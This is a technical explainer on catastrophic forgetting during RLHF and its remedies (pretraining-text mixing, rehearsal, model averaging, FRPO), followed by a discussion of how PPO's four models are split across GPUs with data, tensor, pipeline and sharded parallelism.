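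This loss provides a training signal that the reward lacks. Suppose one example answers "who are you?" with "I am ChatGLM". If the policy gives the name a probability of 90%, the loss on that token is 0.11 and the push on its log-odds is 0.1. If the probability falls to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61 and the push to 0.8, so the correction gets stronger as the ability fades. It works even when the policy has stopped writing the name, whereas PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces.

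A developer has to choose the examples and their weight carefully. The KL penalty is lowest when the policy matches the SFT model, but the loss on an example keeps falling until the policy gives that exact answer a probability of 100%, so the policy is prone to memorising a small set. If the set held 2,000 examples and each of 700 PPO steps used 32 of them, the policy would train on every example about 11 times. The loss also protects only the abilities that the examples use, so the developer first has to find out which abilities the model has lost.

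Hou and colleagues list this loss among their main lessons and write that it can reduce capability shifting. However, they don't report an ablation of it, how often the model produced invalid JSON with and without it, the value of λ, or the number of examples. The support for the method is therefore its reasoning and the developers' experience with their own service.

Their AlignBench results are inconclusive because the benchmark wasn't designed to detect such faults. After PPO, the 32-billion-parameter model's score for professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27. Categories average only about 85 questions, so the standard error is about 0.22, given the standard deviation of 2 points assumed earlier. Chance could easily produce a fall of 0.20. The smaller model's score for professional knowledge rose from 4.80 to 5.93 after PPO, which is also evidence against a systematic loss. The largest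 fall in any category was in the 6-billion-parameter model's score for advanced Chinese, which went from 5.17 to 4.60 after DPO.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues had met the same problem with InstructGPT, and they addressed it with ordinary text instead of example answers. When they trained GPT-3 with plain PPO on customer prompts, its performance fell on several public benchmarks. They call this an alignment tax, meaning the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. They worry that a large loss would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

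In the version they call PPO-ptx, the training objective has an extra term,

γ E[log π_θ(x)],

where x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight. The policy thus practises predicting ordinary text while it learns from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues adopted this version, so "InstructGPT" normally refers to a PPO-ptx model.

The benchmarks that fell included HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Performance also fell on translation and on SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt:

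| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP (F1, out of 100) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Ouyang and colleagues report that adding pretraining text reduced the performance losses on every dataset. The model trained this way, PPO-ptx, scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. On DROP, the pretraining text recovered only about 15% of the loss.

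Some of the fall in DROP scores may reflect a change of style more than a lost ability. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a short reference answer. If the reference is "17 yards", then "The longest field goal was 17 yards" is correct but gets only about half marks. An assistant that has learned to reply in full sentences will lose points this way.

Raising the KL penalty worked less well. In tests on SQuADv2 and DROP, Ouyang and colleagues found a value of γ that reversed the losses with little reduction in reward. Raising β instead reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored either score. A possible explanation is that a higher β holds the policy back on customer requests, where the developer wants it to change, and affects reading tests only indirectly.

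It might also matter which model the penalty keeps the policy close to. The scores are relative to GPT-3, so SFT may have caused some of the loss, and staying close to the SFT model would leave that part in place. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by using GPT-3 itself as the reference model, and got similar results. This suggests that the prompts are the problem, since even a penalty towards GPT-3 applies only on the prompts used for RLHF.

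Mixing in pretraining text had little effect on labelers' preferences overall, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the PPO models were generally more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. This may be because internet text repeats those misconceptions.

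The InstructGPT and ChatGLM remedies preserve different abilities. The pretraining text used for InstructGPT is plentiful, needs no annotators, and exercises a broad range of language skills. But text written before ChatGLM existed can't help that model retain its name. Preserving behaviour that a model first learned during SFT requires SFT examples, which ChatGLM's remedy uses.

### Rehearsing the model's own answers

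Human-written examples are expensive, and the SFT model can already produce many good answers. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) use such answers to help the policy keep its earlier skills. They group the PPO prompts by meaning and keep the initial policy's highest-scoring answers in each group, so that the rehearsal set covers many skills, including those whose answers generally score low. During PPO, they add a next-token loss on these answers with a weight of 0.01.

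They tested this at Tencent on a 176-billion-parameter model, using 1,704 examples from the SFT test data to measure forgetting. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model:

| Training | Better than the SFT model | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 16.9% | 29.3% | 53.8% |
| PPO with the "advantage model" | 9.7% | 8.4% | 81.9% |
| The same, with rehearsal | 10.3% | 8.0% | 81.8% |

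Ordinary PPO clearly damaged the model's performance on these examples in only 100 training steps. Nearly all the improvement came from the advantage model, a reward model that estimates how far an answer's reward exceeds the average for its prompt, with an extra loss that keeps the scores within bounds. Rehearsal raised the margin of wins over losses from 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, which is about the size of the random error in a test of this length.

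The advantage model removes much of the variation in scores between tasks. Peng and colleagues explain that an ordinary reward model can score coding answers much higher than answers to factual questions, which may lead the policy to answer factual questions in the style of coding answers. Some apparent forgetting may therefore come from badly scaled rewards, and a baseline for each prompt, such as ChatGLM's reference answer, might prevent it.

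The small gain from rehearsal may reflect the choice of examples. Peng and colleagues drew theirs from the PPO prompts, so rehearsal, like the KL penalty, does not directly protect abilities that those prompts don't exercise. They describe the method as a way of strengthening that penalty for important examples. They also point out that a developer could take examples from elsewhere, such as a set of mathematics problems, which would address this limitation directly.

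### Averaging the models from before and after

A developer can also leave the training as it is and repair the model afterwards. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, include model merging among the existing remedies for forgetting, since it combines models after training without expensive retraining. In the simplest version, the developer averages each parameter of the SFT model with the same parameter of the RLHF model:

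θ = (1 − α) θ_SFT + α θ_RLHF.

Setting α to 0 gives the SFT model, and setting it to 1 gives the RLHF model. The developer can test several values in between with almost no computation.

A simple calculation shows why a compromise could keep more than half the benefit for less than half the damage. Suppose the SFT model is the best possible at the old tasks along the line between the two models, and the RLHF model is the best at pleasing people. Near its best point, a smooth measure of performance falls roughly with the square of the distance. The damage to old tasks is then α² of its full size, and the benefit of RLHF is 1 − (1 − α)²:

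| α | Benefit kept | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Real models may not follow these curves. The SFT model may not be the best at the old tasks, and a behaviour such as giving the right name can switch abruptly at some value of α. With averaging, unlike with example answers, the developer doesn't need to know in advance what the model has lost. But averaging also partly undoes every improvement RLHF made.

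### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Two research groups compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in 2025 and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, took Llama and Qwen models that already followed instructions and trained each on one new task. The tasks were following exact instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), and reaching a target number with simple arithmetic (Countdown). They then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, along with further tests of mathematics and safety. For SFT, the model imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results in percentage points, where a negative drop is an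 improvement:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

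Chat ability followed the same pattern. The Llama model started with a 41.6% win rate on AlpacaEval. After training on general knowledge, its win rate was 11.6% with SFT and 41.2% with GRPO. After training on Countdown, it was 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with GRPO.

SFT improved performance more than GRPO did on some tasks, so the comparison isn't always between equally successful models. To address this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on earlier abilities hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance only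 with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with considerable forgetting.

**The source of the answers** seems to explain most of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on answers it has just generated, while in SFT it usually trains on answers from another source. If an SFT example is an answer to which the policy gives a probability of one in a million, the push on that answer's log-odds is close to the maximum of 1. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1, the average push is about one in a million, because the policy almost never generates the answer. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly adjusts the balance between things the model already does, whereas SFT can move it towards unfamiliar behavior and disturb other abilities in the process.

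Both groups tested other explanations. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found a similar trade-off in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE without an advantage estimate. It learned less than GRPO but, in most cases, forgot roughly as little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers reduced forgetting. Reinforcement learning on correct answers alone preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from correct and incorrect answers taken from outside sources, forgot roughly as much as SFT.

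The SimPO result raises a concern about methods such as DPO when the preference pairs come from another model. ChatGLM's DPO pairs come from its own SFT model, so they are closer to what the policy would generate, at least when training starts.

A model can keep its earlier abilities even when the training answers come from a slightly older version of itself. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SFT in which the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. It matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Answers written only once, by the initial model, did not give this protection.

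### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34% to 58% in the toy experiment, depending on how they measured the change. A developer who averages two models therefore can't tell from the parameters alone how much the resulting model will forget.

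Shenfeld and colleagues theorize that reinforcement learning finds the successful policy nearest to the starting one. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4. Suppose the starting network answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 8 with 20%, and odd digits the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always correct raises the first two to 75% and 25%, at a KL divergence of 0.22. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every such image "8" also leads to perfect accuracy, but at a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient methods converge to the closest successful policy.

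If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its examples are close to what the model would have written. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that required the smallest possible change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

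The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting in general is weaker. The theorem and the best predictor use opposite directions of KL, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy experiment. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, SFT on the model's own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. SFT on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 but lowered those scores less, by 11.9 points.

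Even if the relationship held reliably on average, a model could still lose a particular ability. For example, it can keep its general scores but start omitting commas from its JSON.

### Whether the finding applies to learned rewards

Both studies used rewards that a program could check, so they don't directly test RLHF. The argument about the source of the answers should still apply, because PPO trains on the policy's own answers whatever supplies the reward. But the claim that reinforcement learning stops at the nearest successful policy depends on success being clearly defined. When every answer to a mathematics problem is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no maximum score, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point for slightly higher scores.

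Chen and colleagues also found, in a simulation, that reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. Over-optimisation can move a policy far from its starting behaviour.

InstructGPT's results on DROP and Peng and colleagues' results with an ordinary reward model both show considerable forgetting after RLHF. These studies compare the trained model only with an earlier version of itself, so SFT on the same prompts might have done more damage. But they show that using reinforcement learning is not enough to keep an assistant's abilities intact.

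The finding also suggests caution about ChatGLM's remedy, because human-written answers are the kind of data that caused forgetting in these experiments. The risk should be low if the model already saw the examples during SFT, since it will give them fairly high probabilities and the updates will be small. New examples in an unfamiliar style would be riskier. For abilities that a program can check, such as writing valid JSON, the developer could have the policy write the answers and keep only those that pass.

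Some forgetting may also be easy to reverse. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt brought back abilities that a model seemed to have lost. Until an ability is restored, though, users' applications can still receive broken JSON.

### When later training erases the effects of RLHF

Later training can also make a model forget what it learned in RLHF. A company may fine-tune a finished assistant for its own purposes, or the developer may add another training stage, like the one that undid the larger Olmo 3 model's gains from DPO. Mixing old examples into RLHF can't prevent this forgetting, because it happens after RLHF is finished.

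Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make the policy robust before the later training begins. Their method, FRPO, imagines every policy within a given KL divergence of the current one and maximises the lowest expected reward among them. This avoids policies that score well but would score badly after a small change. The calculation reduces to maximising

−τ log E[exp(−r(x, y)/τ)],

with the usual KL penalty, where the average is over the policy's answers and τ sets how much weight bad answers get. (The paper writes τ as λ.) When τ is very large, this is just the average reward. When τ is small, a few bad answers count heavily.

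Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.7, while another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 0.8, but with τ at 0.2 it scores only 0.32, while the first still scores 0.7. The method ranks the consistent policy higher because later training could easily make the second policy's bad answers more common.

In one test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples:

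| Method used for the mathematics stage | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Programming (MBPP+) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

FRPO prevented about 70% of the loss without making the model worse at programming. The result depends on τ, but all seven values tested did better than GRPO. The best was 2, which is close to what the theory predicts from the spread of the rewards.

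They also trained Mistral and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. Models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals than those trained with GRPO. Both groups scored about the same on the new task, so the FRPO models hadn't kept more refusals just by learning less. Across 48 combinations of settings for the later fine-tuning, FRPO generally preserved more of the safety reward.

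FRPO's guarantee covers only later training that keeps the policy's KL divergence, averaged over the RLHF prompts, within the chosen limit. FRPO also protects only what the reward measures. If a ChatGLM reward model gave valid and invalid JSON the same score, FRPO's training objective would include no incentive to preserve valid JSON.

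## Dividing the models across GPUs

The hardware that RLHF needs depends mostly on the size of the four models in PPO, and the remedies for forgetting hardly change it. At 32 billion parameters, the four models don't fit in one server.

### Why one server is not enough

A GPU that trains a model must store much more than the model's weights (its parameters). According to *ZeRO* (2019), each parameter takes 16 bytes in the usual set-up. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, in a 16-bit format, and a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight takes another 4. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, which take 4 bytes each.

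The 32-bit copy is necessary because the updates are tiny. Near 0.02, a common 16-bit format can only represent numbers about 0.000015 apart. With ChatGLM's learning rate, a typical step changes a weight by at most about 0.000001, so rounding to 16 bits would erase the change.

The reward and reference models don't train, so they need only their 16-bit weights. Hou and colleagues don't give the size of their critic. If it is as large as the policy, the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM needs:

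| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 512 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 512 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 64 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 64 GB |
| Total | | 1,152 GB |

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. Two servers would leave 8 GB per GPU for activations, the intermediate results a model produces as it processes text, and for the data that generation keeps in memory. Some systems also store gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to 1,280 GB and fills two servers.

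Hou and colleagues used 8 or 16 such servers. Only a small part of that hardware was needed for memory, and the rest made the run faster. Even so, 600 to 800 iterations took two to three days, or roughly four to seven minutes each.

### What each GPU holds and sends

Suppose a developer divides a 60-layer, 32-billion-parameter model across four GPUs. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies the GeLU function to the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B.

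During training, the system first runs a batch of text forward through the layers. It then works backward through them to calculate the gradients. There are four common ways to divide this work:

| Method | What each GPU holds of one layer | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All of it | Gradients for its share of the examples | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | A quarter of each large matrix | Partial results for every token | Twice per layer going forward, twice going backward |
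| Pipeline parallelism | All of it, or none | Results for every token | Only where the next layer is on another GPU |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A quarter, plus the rest while computing | Weights and gradients | Weights before computing each layer, gradients afterwards |

Data parallelism is the simplest method, but it doesn't help a large model fit, because every GPU needs a full copy. Four GPUs have to add up their gradients and share the total to end up with the same weights, an operation called an all-reduce. The formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) implies that each of the four would send 96 GB per update for this model, and that each GPU in a large cluster would send close to 128 GB.

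Tensor parallelism divides individual weight matrices across GPUs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes this for a transformer's feed-forward block, which computes GeLU(XA)B from an input X and weight matrices A and B. The method splits A by columns and B by rows. With four GPUs, the first holds A₁ and B₁ and calculates GeLU(XA₁)B₁. The other three do the same with their own parts, and an all-reduce adds the four results to give the block's output.

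Splitting A by rows instead would require an extra exchange between GPUs before applying GeLU, a function that roughly sets negative numbers to zero. Each GPU would have only part of each sum that goes into GeLU, so the parts would have to be added first. If two GPUs had partial sums of 3 and −2, the correct result would be GeLU(1), or 0.84, but applying GeLU separately and adding the results would give 2.95. The column split avoids this exchange because each GPU has complete sums for its own columns.

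The attention block divides more naturally, because it consists of separate "heads" that a developer can assign to different GPUs. Each block needs one all-reduce in each direction, so the 60-layer model needs 240 all-reduces for every training batch. The GPUs have to wait for each one to finish before they can continue.

Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where the links are fastest. In one cluster of A100 GPUs, described below, links within a server ran at 600 GB per second and links between servers at 25 GB per second. Narayanan and colleagues found that tensor parallelism worked well for models of up to 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80 GB GPUs, but not for larger models.

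Pipeline parallelism sends less data between GPUs. With four GPUs, the first holds layers 1 to 15, the second holds layers 16 to 30, and so on, so results cross between GPUs only three times in the forward pass and three times in the backward pass. This makes it suitable for the slower links between servers.

Developers can combine these methods. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. They trained a model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of the hardware's theoretical peak speed.

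### Fully sharded data parallelism

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) keeps the simplicity of data parallelism without storing a full copy of the model on every GPU. Each GPU stores a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Before computing a layer, it collects that layer's missing weights from the other GPUs. It discards them afterwards and collects them again for the backward pass.

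Collecting the weights uses extra bandwidth. In a large cluster, each GPU sends about 64 GB of weights for the forward pass, 64 GB for the backward pass and 64 GB of gradients. The total of 192 GB is 50% more than with ordinary data parallelism. If the system splits a batch into several parts to save memory, it usually collects the weights again for each part.

Hou and colleagues say this heavy communication made public RLHF systems based on FSDP too slow for training all the parameters of a large model, but they report no measurements. On models with 175 and 530 billion parameters, Narayanan and colleagues found their own combination 70% faster than ZeRO-3, which works the same way as FSDP. Those models are much larger than ChatGLM, so the gap may be smaller at 32 billion parameters.

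The problem is far worse during generation. Every new token requires another pass through all the layers, so generating text with FSDP would require collecting all the weights for each token. With eight servers, each server would receive 56 GB from the others. At 25 GB per second this takes 2.2 seconds, so a 380-token answer would take about 14 minutes. A batch of answers could share the same transfers, but would still take 14 minutes.

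A milder version splits only the optimiser state and gradients across GPUs and keeps a full copy of the weights on each one. According to *InternEvo* (2024), this adds no communication.

### Pipeline bubbles

In a pipeline, the second GPU can't start until the first has finished its layers. If the whole batch goes through at once, only one GPU works at a time. Developers therefore split the batch into micro-batches. When the first micro-batch moves to the second GPU, the first GPU starts on the next micro-batch.

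Some idle time remains at the start, when the later GPUs have nothing to do yet, and at the end, when the earlier ones have finished. This idle time is called a bubble. Suppose there are *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, and each stage takes one step per micro-batch. The last micro-batch enters the pipeline at step *m* and needs another *p* − 1 steps to reach the last stage. Each GPU works for *m* of the *m* + *p* − 1 steps, so the idle fraction is

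(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse, so the fraction is the same for both passes together. With four stages, it is:

| Micro-batches | Idle fraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 32 | 9% |

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found in *GPipe* that, with one micro-batch, eight processors trained a transformer only 1.3 times as fast as two did. With 32 micro-batches, the eight were 6.3 times as fast as two processors with one micro-batch.

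Large training batches make bubbles easy to control. GLM-130B, ChatGLM's predecessor, was pretrained with 8 stages and 176 micro-batches. The formula gives an idle fraction of 3.8%, and *GLM-130B* (2022) reports the same figure.

Better schedules can also reduce the time GPUs sit idle. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) describes splitting the backward pass into two parts and running one of them in the idle gaps. With 16 stages and 48 micro-batches, this lowers the calculated idle fraction from 27% to 7%.

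### Why generation doesn't suit a pipeline

Generating text has no backward pass, so it can't use that technique. During training the whole answer already exists and the model processes all its tokens in one pass, but during generation the model can't start on a token until the previous one has come out of the last stage. Generating a 380-token answer therefore takes 380 passes through the pipeline. If the system waits for every answer in the batch to get its next token before continuing, the bubble recurs with each token instead of once per update.

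The system could keep all the GPUs busy by dividing the answers into groups and working on a different group at each stage. But this may not make generation any faster. To produce a token, a GPU has to read its weights from memory, which takes the same time however many answers it is working on. With small batches, this reading takes up most of the time.

Suppose one GPU takes 40 milliseconds to read all the weights, so each of four pipeline stages takes 10 milliseconds. If the batch stays whole, every answer gets a new token every 40 milliseconds, and each GPU is idle 75% of the time. If the system divides the batch into four groups, no GPU is idle, but they read the same weights four times as often, and each group still needs 40 milliseconds per token. With tensor parallelism, all four GPUs read their quarter of every layer at once, so a token takes 10 milliseconds plus communication time.

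Generation is inefficient. In the set-up described in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), it accounted for about 20% of the computation but took most of the time in a breakdown of one small model's training.

### How ChatGLM's developers divided the work

Hou and colleagues report that generation generally takes more than 80% of PPO's training time. If pipeline parallelism doubled generation time, a 100-hour run would take more than 180 hours. They therefore used only data and tensor parallelism for PPO. DPO trains on existing answers, so they could use all three kinds of parallelism for it, as they did for SFT.

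PPO alternates between updating the weights and generating text, and one layout has to serve both. This is described later in the paper as "the fusion of both gradient descent and inference", and it appears to be what the phrase "model parallelism with fused gradient-descent" in the abstract refers to. The paper doesn't describe a new optimiser, though the phrase sounds like one.

Data and tensor parallelism alone don't quite solve the memory problem. If the developer splits all four models across the eight GPUs of a server and copies this arrangement to the other servers, each GPU needs 1,152 / 8, or 144 GB. It has 80. Hou and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. One solution is to split the optimiser state across the copies as well. With eight servers, each GPU would hold:

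- 32 GB of weights and gradients for the policy and critic
- 12 GB of optimiser state
- 16 GB of weights for the reward and reference models

That comes to 60 GB, which leaves 20 GB for activations and generation.

### Where to put the four models

Another solution is to put the models on different GPUs. The policy can then train at the same time as the critic, and the reward model can score answers while the reference model calculates its probabilities. But only the policy runs during generation, so the GPUs with the other models are idle. Putting all four models on the same GPUs avoids this, but they have to run one at a time and share the memory.

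A system can also move data to the server's ordinary memory when a stage doesn't need it. In the layout above, generation doesn't use the 12 GB of optimiser state on each GPU. If the connection carries 20 GB per second, moving this state takes 0.6 seconds each way, which is negligible in an iteration of several minutes.

DeepSpeed-Chat, a Microsoft system, puts the models on the same GPUs and divides the policy differently for training and generation. For training, it splits the policy's weights, gradients and optimiser state across the GPUs, as FSDP does. For generation, it switches to tensor parallelism so that the GPUs don't have to collect all the weights for every token. On servers with several GPUs, Yao and colleagues measured 6 to 19 times the throughput of Colossal-AI, an earlier system, and 1.4 to 10.5 times that of Hugging Face's software.

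The paper's headline training times are less useful for planning. It reports training a 30-billion-parameter model on eight 80 GB GPUs in 18 hours, or 144 GPU-hours, while ChatGLM's runs took roughly 3,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours. Much of the difference comes from the workload. The DeepSpeed-Chat runs made a single pass through about 132,000 prompts with 256-token answers, in only about 130 steps of up to 1,024 prompts each.

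The reward model was also tiny in the runs that the paper breaks down by stage, at 350 million parameters. One of these runs trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on eight 40 GB GPUs. If the critic and reward model had been as large as the policy, the four models would have needed 468 GB, more than the 320 GB available.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, tested models of equal size, which is closer to ChatGLM's case. They used up to 128 A100 GPUs and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. HybridFlow lets the developer choose any placement, and a search program estimates which one will be fastest. With all four models the same size, the best placements were:

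| GPUs | Model size | Fastest placement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 64 | All sizes tested | All four models together |
| 96 | 13 or 34 billion | Policy and reference model on one half, critic and reward model on the other |
| 128 | 34 billion | The same split |
| 128 | 13 billion | All apart: 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic, 16 for each of the others |

Putting the models on separate GPUs works better in large clusters because the batch size stays fixed. When every model runs on all 128 GPUs, each GPU gets too few examples to run efficiently, and communication takes up more of the time. Based on these results, a developer with ChatGLM's 32-billion-parameter models should probably run them together on 64 GPUs but split them into two groups on 128.

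HybridFlow also reduces the data transfer and memory needed to change the policy's layout between training and generation. Suppose the system splits a 7-billion-parameter policy (14 GB of weights) eight ways for training but only two ways for generation, so that it can run several copies at once. Each GPU holds an eighth of the weights after training and needs half of them for generation. A simple system collects all the weights on every GPU and then discards what each one doesn't need. HybridFlow groups the GPUs so that each keeps the eighth it already has and receives only three more eighths, or 5.25 GB. This also avoids storing a second copy of the training weights.

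Using different layouts for the two stages helped. For the 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, generation took 60% less time with the policy split two ways than with it split eight ways. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 36% less time with a four-way split. Dividing the weights over more GPUs speeds up reading them, but it also gives each GPU smaller pieces of work and adds communication, so more tensor parallelism isn't always better.

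Sheng and colleagues report that HybridFlow ran PPO 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on average, 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which puts every model on separate GPUs, and 12.52 times as fast as NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner. The last figure is weak evidence about placement, because NeMo-Aligner's generation software didn't store intermediate results for earlier tokens and had to recalculate them for every new one. The tests also forced all answers to be 1,024 tokens long. Real answers vary in length, so some GPUs have to wait for the longest ones to finish.

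### What mixture-of-experts models changed

ChatGLM and the Llama models in these tests use all their parameters for every token. Many large models of 2025 and 2026 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a small network called a router picks a few experts, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their results.

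A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its parameters in memory but uses only some of them for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the policy alone takes about 11 TB of memory, or 18 of ChatGLM's servers. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The same calculation gives 45 TB, or 70 servers. Lower-precision formats reduce these figures, but a critic of the same size would still double them. Methods such as GRPO, which have no critic, therefore save much more memory with these models than they would with ChatGLM.

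MoE models also need expert parallelism, which keeps each expert whole, puts different experts on different GPUs, and sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Tensor parallelism would cut the already small experts into pieces too small to process efficiently, and FSDP would collect every expert's weights even though each token uses only a few experts.

*Tevatron Meets Megatron* (2026) gives a small example, though it trains a search-ranking model rather than a chat assistant. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each MoE layer, and each of the 16 GPUs held eight experts from each layer. Memory use peaked at 79 GiB per GPU. Dividing the 16 bytes per parameter evenly would account for only about 28 GiB of this, so activations and duplicated parts of the model can add substantially to the basic estimate.

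Spreading experts across GPUs adds communication, since tokens have to travel between GPUs in every MoE layer. Without optimisation, this communication can take up to 60% of training time in models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over several servers, according to the Megatron Core report. The router may also send many tokens to one expert and few to another, which leaves some GPUs overloaded and others idle.

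FSDP has returned, now combined with other methods. *MOLT* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system for models with up to a trillion parameters. The system stores a slice of every parameter on each GPU and adds tensor and expert parallelism. It also splits long texts across GPUs, because the records of an AI agent's work can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Generation still takes most of the time. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter MoE model, *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took 87% of each reinforcement learning step, training 10% and transferring the new weights 3%. Generation averaged 3.4 hours per step, which puts the transfer at about 7 minutes. *TENT* (2026) reports faster transfers, updating trillion-parameter models across 256 GPUs within tens of seconds.

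ChatGLM's developers at Zhipu have also moved away from a single layout for training and generation. *GLM-4.5* describes their newer system, slime, which can run the two on the same GPUs or on different ones. For agent tasks, whose answers take much longer to finish, slime runs training and generation on separate GPUs.

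## Speeding up generation, and the errors this introduces

Hou and colleagues found that generation generally takes more than 80% of PPO's training time, so a developer who wants shorter runs has to start there. The rest of the run limits how much this can help. If generation takes 80 hours of a 100-hour run, making it four times as fast cuts it to 20 hours and the run to 40. In general, if generation takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole run becomes

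1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With *f* at 0.8, this gives:

| Speed-up of generation | Length of a 100-hour run | Speed-up of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 hours | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 40 hours | 2.5 times |
| 12 times | 27 hours | 3.75 times |
| Instant generation | 20 hours | 5 times |

Developers can speed up generation by using faster software and by generating new answers while the policy is still training on earlier ones. Both methods introduce an error, because the policy then trains on answers drawn from slightly different probabilities than its own.

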